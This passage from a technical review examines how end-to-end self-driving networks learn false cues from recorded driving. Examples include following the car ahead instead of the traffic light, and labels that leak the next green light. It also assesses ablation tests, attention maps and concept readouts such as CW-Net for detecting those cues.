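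According to the release notes, a driving network won't exploit the simulator's errors as long as it is smaller than the simulator, but the notes describe no test of this prediction. Schäfer claims more modestly that a generated video has less predictable errors. A small network could still learn a simple regularity in images generated by a large one. The world model also receives frames from the recorded future so that its simulated car can return to the human's path, and these frames might leave hints of the correct answer in the generated images.

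Testing in a second simulator is a partial check, since its images are unlikely to contain the same errors. Goff and colleagues tested their networks in MetaDrive, a simulator they hadn't used for training, as well as in customers' cars.

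## Other vehicles and roadside objects as false cues

Other vehicles are harder to judge as cues than route points or rendering errors, because the brake lights of the car ahead usually do give a driver a reason to brake, unlike the dashboard lamp in de Haan and colleagues' example, which never does. The car ahead is a false cue only when the network uses it in place of something else, such as a traffic light that the network ignores.

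### Separating the car ahead from the traffic light

In recordings, the car ahead is stopped at most red lights and drives off when the light turns green. A network could imitate the recorded driver by responding to the light or by following the car. The recordings rarely show which cue the network uses, because the two nearly always agree. In a simulator, an engineer can make them disagree by keeping the light red while the car ahead drives off.

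| Light | Car ahead | Network that obeys the light | Network that follows the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stopped | Waits | Waits |
| Green | Drives off | Crosses | Crosses |
| Green | Stays stopped | Waits | Waits |
| Red | Drives off | Waits at the stop line | Crosses |

Only the last row distinguishes the two networks. Even in that case, a careful driver would roll forward to the stop line, so the test has to count only the cars that cross the line rather than every car that moves.

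The test also needs a control, because a network that can't recognise red lights would cross in the last row too. The control is the same red light with no car ahead. The effect of the car ahead is then

$$P(\text{cross} \mid \text{red},\, do(\text{car ahead drives off})) - P(\text{cross} \mid \text{red},\, do(\text{no car ahead})).$$

If a network crosses on red in 60% of trials behind a departing car and in 55% of trials with no car ahead, the departing car explains only a small part of its violations. An experimenter can use the same design to test the effect of cross traffic by keeping the light red, stopping the crossing cars and checking whether the network sets off.

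### What tests of red-light running have measured

Researchers appear to have measured few cases of this false cue. Several studies count how often networks run red lights, but their counts don't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the traffic.

*SAM* (2019) describes a network that learns when the expert intends to stop, and compares it with Codevilla and colleagues' network in CARLA streets without other road users. The older network crossed junctions on green only 42% of the time, compared with 87% for the new one. There were no other cars to follow, so a network can run many red lights without this shortcut. The ordinary network that Chuang and colleagues tested in dense traffic crossed on green even less often, but their count doesn't include what the cars ahead were doing.

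In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) put four CARLA driving networks into difficult situations in which a safe response was always possible. The networks' failures across all the tests included traffic violations. One test comes close to testing whether a departing car would lead a network to cross on red. The light changes from green to yellow just after the start, and a stationary car stands beyond the junction. But that car never moves, so the test can't answer the question. In a standard CARLA scenario that they describe, a car appears 25 metres ahead, drives at 10 metres per second and brakes as hard as it can 20 metres before the junction. This scenario has a similar limit, because braking behind the car is right whatever the light shows.

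Samsami and colleagues' CIM follows the surrounding cars at traffic lights, but only because it has no information about the lights. Cultrera and colleagues thought that moving traffic helped stalled cars to restart. The network could have learned to treat other vehicles' movement as a cue to restart, but any change in the scene might have the same effect.

*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests a driving model that receives a structured description of the scene along with its other inputs. When the researchers changed the light in this description from green to red and left the traffic unchanged, the car slowed and braked before the stop line. This is good evidence that the model used the light, although it could have used the car ahead as well.

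*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes how to make the same kind of change in a camera image:

1. An object detector lists what is in the front camera image.
2. A vision-language model proposes at most one change, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian.
3. An image generator makes the change.
4. The planner runs again with the edited image, while the car's past motion and intended direction stay the same.

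Changing the light from green to red in frames where the car ahead is driving off would come close to separating the network's response to the light from its response to the car. But the image generator might also alter other parts of the picture, so a changed plan wouldn't be conclusive without control edits that leave the light unchanged.

According to *CarPLAN* (2026), the planner PLUTO counters causal confusion by training on altered copies of recorded scenes, some without the leading vehicle and others with the traffic light inverted. PLUTO learns to represent these copies, called negative samples, differently from the original scene, which should make it sensitive to both the light and the car ahead. The remedy shows that developers expect confusion here, but it doesn't measure how often a planner follows the wrong cue.

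A driver's reaction to the car ahead can also depend on a light that the network can't detect. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (2020) simulates a driver who slows by 5 kilometres per hour whenever the indicator light of the car ahead is on. The imitator receives only a noisy reading of the driver's speed, and ordinary imitation fails. The light is a true cause of the driver's slowing, but the imitator's only input results from the driver's earlier reactions to it.

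### Traffic lights inferred from traffic

In nuPlan, the state of a traffic light is hard to separate from the movement of the surrounding cars. *Towards learning-based planning* explains that the benchmark's software infers the state of each light from how vehicles move. If the vehicles on a lane are standing still or slowing down, it infers that their light is probably red. If they are moving, it infers green, a label that also covers yellow. The inferred changes lag slightly behind the real ones because drivers take time to react.

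The method recovered the state of 5.2 times as many lights as an image detector did, and the detector was right about only 66.4% of the visible lights.

But data labelled this way can hardly include the informative case, in which the light is red and the car ahead drives off. If the only car in a lane ran a red light, the software would probably record the light as green. A planner trained on these labels therefore gets its information about the light partly from other drivers' behaviour, even if it ignores the other vehicles in its input.

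The nuPlan benchmark's score also doesn't penalise red-light violations. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that giving a nuPlan policy the state of the lights improved its scores in all six test settings. Adding a reward for obeying red lights then cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, but it lowered all six scores. A planner that followed other cars through red lights could therefore still score well.

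### Labels that reveal the next green light

Recordings of cars waiting at red lights can also encourage a network to rely on false cues. The target for each frame is usually the path the driver took over the next few seconds. If the light turns green within that time, the target includes the car's departure, even though the current image may show no sign that the light is about to change. Chang, Kim and colleagues call this future leakage in a 2026 conference paper, *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

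Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames per second, and sets off as soon as it turns green. If the target path covers the next two seconds, it includes some movement in the last 20 of the 300 waiting frames. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the target path for the last waiting frame ends nearly 4 metres ahead. The light is red in all 300 frames, so the network can't use it to distinguish those 20 from the rest. It could use cross traffic coming to a halt, which often happens shortly before the waiting driver's light turns green. A network that learned this cue would start when the cross traffic stopped, even if its own light stayed red.

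Cross traffic is only a plausible example of a false cue, since Chang and colleagues don't identify the cues their network used. They show a case in which the network tried to accelerate, or switched back and forth between actions, while the light was still red.

Their remedy changes the training targets but not the inputs. Software finds each moment when the relevant light turns green, or when a stationary car goes from steady braking to acceleration. For a fixed interval before that moment, it replaces the targets with a path that stays at the car's current position and an action of full braking. Predicting the change therefore no longer lowers the training loss.

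Chang and colleagues trained one network on the original labels and one on the corrected labels, using about 2.6 million frames from MORAI, a simulator with models of Korean roads. They tested both in ten scenarios, three times each. The average driving score rose from 72.99 with the original labels to 87.18 with the corrected ones. They report this as an improvement of about 14%, but it is 14 points, or 19% of the original score.

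The score improved in every scenario, which is strong evidence that the labels mattered but weaker evidence about traffic lights. The average gain was 12 points in the three scenarios that list traffic-light compliance as a test item and 15 in the other seven. The largest gain, from 73.15 to 98.33, came in a roundabout. Corrected labels could help there too, because they apply to every departure from a standstill, but the paper gives no separate rate of early starts or red-light violations. It also doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

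### Deleting road users that did not matter

A broader test for false cues is to remove the vehicles that didn't affect what the driver did. Bansal and colleagues tested ChauffeurNet on scenes with and without other vehicles, but they didn't separate relevant vehicles from irrelevant ones. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people separate them in recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

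Roelofs and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second recording and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that influenced how the recording car drove. They told the labellers to include doubtful cases, and counted a road user as relevant if at least one of the five had marked it. Even with this broad definition, only 13% of all road users counted as relevant, and about 24% of those had only one vote. The relevant road users were 28.4 metres away on average, compared with 49.4 metres for all road users.

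The researchers then deleted the irrelevant road users and checked whether three motion forecasters changed their predictions. A motion forecaster predicts where a road user will go and doesn't control a car. These forecasters predicted the path of the recording car itself, six guesses at a time, and the score uses whichever guess was closest:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,6}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t^{\,k} - y_t \rVert,$$

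where $\hat{y}_t^{\,k}$ is the position in guess $k$ at time $t$ and $y_t$ is the recorded position.

| Forecaster | Error with all road users | Error without irrelevant ones | Average change per scene | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

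The average error rose by only 3 to 6%. The figures in the last column are much larger because they count improvements and deteriorations alike. If the error rises by half a metre in one scene and falls by half a metre in another, the average error stays the same, but the average size of the change is half a metre. For MultiPath++, deleting the irrelevant road users improved the prediction in 43% of scenes.

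In most scenes, the error barely changed, but in a minority it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres. In one example, the forecaster no longer predicted the right turn the car had made. In others, its predictions broke the rules of the road map, which suggests it had used other vehicles to infer where a car can drive.

Some of the sensitivity could come from the deletion itself, because removing 87% of the road users leaves an unusually empty scene. The effect was much smaller when the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. The average change across the models was then 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the relevant ones. The forecasters therefore distinguished the two groups to some extent.

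A vehicle that the labellers left unmarked can still be useful evidence. In a queue of five cars, Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead, even if the first car's braking would eventually affect that car. A good driver would also treat the first car's braking as an early warning. If deleting the first car changes a model's prediction, the model isn't necessarily relying on a false cue.

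Randomly removing stationary road users during training made MultiPath++ somewhat less sensitive, reducing the change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Its error on the unaltered scenes also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. More training data reduced the sensitivity too. Both results fit Roelofs and colleagues' suggestion that the models had overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park. But the models were only used for forecasting, so the results don't show that a policy with the same sensitivity would drive worse.

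A network can also respond to the right vehicle but depend on irrelevant features of it. Codevilla and colleagues observed that their policy reacted better to common vehicle models and colours, although a car's colour has no bearing on whether to brake for it. An engineer could measure the effect by replaying the same encounter and changing only the model or colour of the car ahead.

### Auditing a planner for irrelevant objects

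*CausalAgents* needed human labels, which a developer rarely has for every scene. In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a check that uses simple physics instead. The manuscript has no named journal or conference, so its claims need more caution than those of a reviewed paper. It opens with the example of a planner that slows down near a particular building facade or roadside object because drivers in the recordings often did so there.

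The method first measures how much each detected object, such as a car or a pedestrian, affects the plan. It removes object $i$ from the planner's internal list and computes how far the plan moves:

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q, e) \rVert,$$

where $f$ is the planner, $Q$ the full list, $e$ the car's own state and $f_{\setminus i}$ the planner without object $i$. Dividing $r_i$ by the largest value in the frame gives an influence $\tilde{I}_i$ between 0 and 1.

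The second part is a plausibility score $\rho_i$, also between 0 and 1. It is high if the object is in the car's path or on course to collide with it soon, and it also takes into account the type of object and the detector's confidence. For the real planner, the final score is essentially

$$\text{score}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1 - \rho_i),$$

with the score set to zero if $\rho_i$ is at least 0.6. The method flags scores above 0.5. A parked car far off to the side with an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.05 would score 0.86, so the method would flag it. It would never flag a car directly ahead with a plausibility of 0.8, however strongly the planner depended on it. That makes the method unsuitable for finding a planner that uses the car ahead in place of a traffic light.

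Guo and colleagues describe an audit of several public planners but report results for only one real planner, SparseDrive. They examined 81 frames from a small part of nuScenes, with 4,016 detected objects. On a relative scale, removing a relevant object changed the plan by an average of 0.046, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. The planner therefore depended mostly on objects that could affect the car.

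They also found that removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing an average relevant one. This exaggerates the problem because it compares the largest of dozens of irrelevant values in each frame with an average relevant value. The influence score has a related weakness. It is relative to the largest value in the frame, so some object always scores 1, even if removing it hardly changes the plan.

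Low plausibility doesn't prove a cue is false, either. Cars stopped in the next lane may be unable to hit the planner's car, but they can be a sign that a pedestrian is crossing in front of them. The physics score measures only whether an object could get in the way, not what a driver can infer from it about the rest of the scene.

In one real frame, the method flagged several roadside objects that influenced SparseDrive's plan about as much as the car ahead did. Guo and colleagues report no test with a building facade. Because real recordings have no labels showing which cues are false, they also built 400 artificial scenes with a simple mock planner programmed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The method found 89% of the false cues, and 95% of the objects it flagged were false cues. A method that used influence alone found 92% of the false cues, but only 34% of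 the objects it flagged were false cues. These results show that the method can find planted shortcuts, but not that a trained planner brakes for mailboxes.

As a remedy, the method removes the flagged objects and plans again. In one artificial scene, the mock planner then covered 35.9 metres instead of 23.0, because it no longer braked for objects beside the road. The effect on SparseDrive was small. A stability measure, which equals 1 if removing irrelevant objects leaves the plan unchanged, rose from 0.887 to 0.896. The collision rate went from zero to 0.08%, and the distance from the human path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, although Guo and colleagues describe the distance as unchanged. They leave closed-loop tests to future work, so the audit doesn't show whether these dependencies, or their removal, affect how SparseDrive drives.

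## What attention maps and concept readouts showed

CADET needs a planner with an internal list of objects, which a network that turns camera images directly into steering doesn't have. Researchers often start with an attention map or a saliency map to find out what such a network relies on.

### Masking what a steering network attended to

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) combined a heat map with input ablation. Their network receives video from a front camera and predicts how sharply the human driver is turning. They used about 16 hours of recordings from comma.ai, Udacity and a Hyundai research centre.

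The network divides each image into 200 cells and describes each cell $i$ with a list of features $x_i$. An attention layer gives every cell a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on $\alpha_i x_i$. A cell with almost no weight can hardly affect the steering, but a cell with a large weight may not affect it either. Kim and Canny explain that the attention layer has to give weight to everything that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, before the later layers identify what is there.

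They therefore tested each highlighted area separately:

1. Scatter 500 points over the heat map, with more points where the attention weights are large.
2. Group nearby points into clusters and draw an outline around each cluster.
3. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the region on the map if the steering prediction gets worse, and remove it otherwise.

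On unfiltered attention maps, 62% of the highlighted regions in the comma.ai recordings and 58% in the Hyundai recordings had no effect on the steering, so they did not help explain why the network steered as it did. The attention layer did not harm open-loop accuracy. On the comma.ai recordings, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a standard network without it.

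Kim and Canny use "spurious" for regions that have no effect on the output. A shortcut cue does affect the output, so it isn't spurious in this sense, and the filter should leave it on the map along with the lane markings and the vehicles ahead. A person would still have to recognise it as a shortcut.

Masking one region at a time can also miss regions that the network uses. If a network can follow either of two lane lines, blacking out one of them may change nothing, and the test would then remove both lines from the map. The test also keeps a region only if masking it makes the prediction worse. If an object misleads the network, blacking it out could bring the steering closer to the human's, and the test might discard an object that a developer needs to know about.

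The experiment could not have revealed most of the cues in the earlier cases. It covered only steering, and Kim and Canny left out all frames with the car moving slower than 1 metre per second, so the inertia problem could not appear. They also didn't let the network drive.

### Why heat maps miss speed and past motion

A car's speed usually enters a network as a number, so an attention map over the camera images doesn't cover it. Even if a planner relied only on speed, the map would still highlight something in the images, because its weights must add up to one.

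Past motion does appear in the images, but only in the difference between frames. Suppose two simple networks look at the brightness $x$ of one patch of road in the current frame and the previous one:

$$f_1 = w\,(x_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad f_2 = w\,(x_t + x_{t-1}).$$

The first network, $f_1$, responds to change between frames, and so to the car's motion. The second, $f_2$, responds to how bright the patch is. A saliency map measures a network's sensitivity to each frame, which is $w$ and $-w$ in $f_1$ and $w$ for both frames in $f_2$. Many maps show only the size of the sensitivity, not its sign, so they would be identical for the two networks. A highlighted patch of road could therefore mean that a network is locating the lane or measuring the car's speed.

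Information about past motion can also bypass the map altogether. Kim and Canny's network processes frames in sequence and carries a memory from each frame to the next. Its steering output depends on the weighted image cells and on this memory, but the heat map shows only the weights of the cells. Their training data also rewarded continuity, because they smoothed the recorded steering angle $\theta_t$ with

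$$\hat\theta_t = 0.05\,\theta_t + 0.95\,\hat\theta_{t-1}.$$

At 20 frames per second, each smoothed steering angle is mostly a copy of the one before. A network could lower its error by reusing the turn it had inferred from earlier frames, much like the copying networks that Wen and colleagues later studied. The paper doesn't show that this network did so, but its heat maps would look normal even if it had.

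An attention map shows where a network attends but not what it finds there. Cultrera and colleagues note that their maps could show the network attending to a traffic light, but could not show whether it took the light to be red or green. Their network did have a separate attention weight for the car's speed and previous commands. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) likewise warns that a heat map may not satisfy a developer building a steering network.

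### A test with planted cues

Developers usually inspect a network without knowing which false cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in that situation. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, rather than driving data. In these images, they could plant a cue and verify that the network had learned it.

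In one experiment, the network estimated age groups from X-rays of hands. The researchers put a hospital's text tag on every training image from the youngest group. In other experiments, they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. To check that a network relied on the cue, they took images $x$ that it had not assigned to the marked class $j$, added the cue and counted how many it then moved into that class:

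$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They counted a network as flawed if the score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for all three cues.

Heat maps highlighted the tag in the flawed network. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the maps from four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps of the sound network, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a network relied on it when it didn't. All the methods struggled more to show that a network relied on the background blur, even when the researchers knew the blur was there.

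Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
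|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the three explanations led participants to clearly reject the flawed model without a warning, although each lowered its rating by a point. When participants were warned, only the concept scores led them to clearly reject it. These scores estimate how strongly an output depends on a named concept, such as the tag, so someone has to think of the concept first.

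A driving network's false cues are probably no easier to find. The tag resembles the dashboard lamp in de Haan and colleagues' example, since both are small objects in a fixed place. The car's speed and past motion are more like the blur, which has no distinct shape for a viewer to notice. This is only an analogy, because the study tested single-image classifiers, not systems that act over time.

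*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also questions the negative result, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues if researchers compare explanations from networks that rely on a cue with explanations from networks that don't. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave only weakly similar maps for the flawed and the sound network. But a developer who has no sound version of a network can't make this comparison.

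### Attention over the car's own readings

Methods that don't depend on a picture avoid some of these problems, though someone still has to choose what to change or look for. An engineer can change the speed value given to the network, even though no part of an image shows it. Doing so moved the plans by metres in the tests of AdaptiveAD in 2025 and CausalVAD in 2026. An engineer can also use a probe to look for the previous action anywhere in the features, as Chuang and colleagues did.

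*CAR Planner*, an anonymous draft from 2026, applies attention maps to the car's own readings. It starts from the nuPlan planner that Cheng and colleagues trained with random dropout of these readings. An attention layer in that planner assigns a weight to each of six inputs: two position coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. In one difficult scene shown in the draft, the weights gradually shifted to a few inputs, mainly acceleration, before the car collided. The draft calls this attention collapse and treats it as a sign of shortcut learning.

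Its remedy limits how unequal the weights $a_1,\dots,a_6$ may become. The inequality is

$$d(a) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left|a_i - \frac{1}{6}\right|,$$

which is 0 if all six inputs have the same weight and about 0.28 if one input has all of it. Training adds a penalty when the average of $d$ over a batch of examples exceeds 0.12, and the penalty becomes stronger each time this happens. The limit is fairly loose. One input could have 53% of the weight, with the rest shared equally, and still meet it.

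The draft compares three versions of the planner that differ only in this respect, using 280 random and 280 hard scenes. It also tests each version with one of the six inputs removed, on the reasoning that a planner that relies heavily on a few inputs should lose more performance when one is missing. The table gives driving scores out of 100, with the drop from removing an input shown in brackets.

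| Test | No remedy | Random dropout | Limit on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, replayed traffic | 80.0 (2.1) | 85.2 (1.3) | 85.9 (0.8) |
| Random scenes, reactive traffic | 74.5 (0.8) | 79.4 (6.6) | 78.3 (0.3) |
| Hard scenes, replayed traffic | 65.3 (1.4) | 70.0 (0.8) | 70.8 (2.2) |
| Hard scenes, reactive traffic | 53.1 (3.2) | 59.8 (2.9) | 66.1 (1.9) |

The limit clearly improved driving over the version without a remedy. It did much better than dropout only in hard scenes with reactive traffic, where the collision score also rose from 85.8 to 91.8. The other differences from dropout are about a point in either direction, and the draft gives a single score for each planner and test.

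It is much less certain that the gain comes from breaking a shortcut. Removing an input lowered the new planner's score less than its rivals' scores in three of the tests, but more in hard scenes with replayed traffic. The draft omits which input was removed and whether the planners were retrained without it. The new planner's open-loop score also rose, from 83.3 to 86.3 in hard scenes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, weakening the planner's reliance on its own readings lowered the open-loop score, as one would expect when a network loses a useful shortcut.

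The attention weights are also hard to interpret. The layer's output is a weighted sum, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on input $i$ and $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents that input. An input with a small weight can still dominate the sum if its $v_i$ is large. The concentration may also have a harmless cause. During training, the software expresses all coordinates relative to the car. If that includes the car's own position and heading, those three inputs are always zero, and a planner that works well would put most of its attention on the other three. The draft shows one scene with the collapse and one without it, so it remains unclear how often the collapse happens or whether it leads to collisions.

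### A concept readout on a self-driving car

A concept readout translates a network's internal features into named conditions, such as "close to cyclist", which a heat map does not provide. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, tested one on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

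The car used an experimental planner trained on 80 hours of human driving with inverse reinforcement learning. This method fits a scoring rule so that the paths people chose score well, and the planner then uses that rule to pick paths. Inverse reinforcement learning differs from behavioural cloning, but its scoring rule can also contain misleading correlations from the recordings.

The readout, called CW-Net, sits in the middle of the planner:

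1. The planner's first layers turn the sensor data into internal features.
2. CW-Net estimates from these features which concepts apply to the scene.
3. The last layers choose a path on the basis of the concepts.
4. A screen displays the concepts to the person in the driver's seat.

Step 3 is the main difference from an ordinary probe, because the displayed concepts feed into the decision and so can't be by-products that the planner ignores. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and to reproduce the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says its driving ability differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Tomov is a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior authors.

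In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

Removing the cone was a physical input ablation, and it is good evidence that the driver's explanation was wrong. The display gave a better but incomplete explanation, since it showed the concept behind the stop but not what in the scene had triggered it. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data, which is plausible because something at that spot may have resembled places where recorded drivers had stopped behind other cars. To find the cue, the researchers would have had to keep changing the scene until the car drove through.

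In the second case, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The readout indicated that it wasn't, and follow-up analyses confirmed that a separate emergency system had been braking the car. MIT News reports that the planner's own path would have led to a collision. It writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. After seeing the display, the driver became more careful around cyclists.

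This fault is the reverse of a shortcut, because the planner ignored a true cause instead of using a false one. The car's behaviour in closed loop still looked correct. A test that counted only collisions would have passed the planner, because the backup system prevented the crashes.

The readout's errors make both cases harder to interpret. Kenny and colleagues found that the concepts had weak precision, so CW-Net too often detected conditions that weren't present. Because the concepts determine the path, a false detection could itself stop the car. The phantom vehicle may therefore have come from the original planner's features or from the added layer, and only running the original planner at the same spot could show which. In another case, with a parked car, the readout ran alongside the planner only as a probe and did not affect the driving.

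CW-Net is also limited to the concepts its developers labelled. If a planner had learned to slow down at a familiar junction, or to keep braking because it was already braking, the display could not show this without a label for it. It would instead show the closest labelled concept, perhaps another stopped vehicle.
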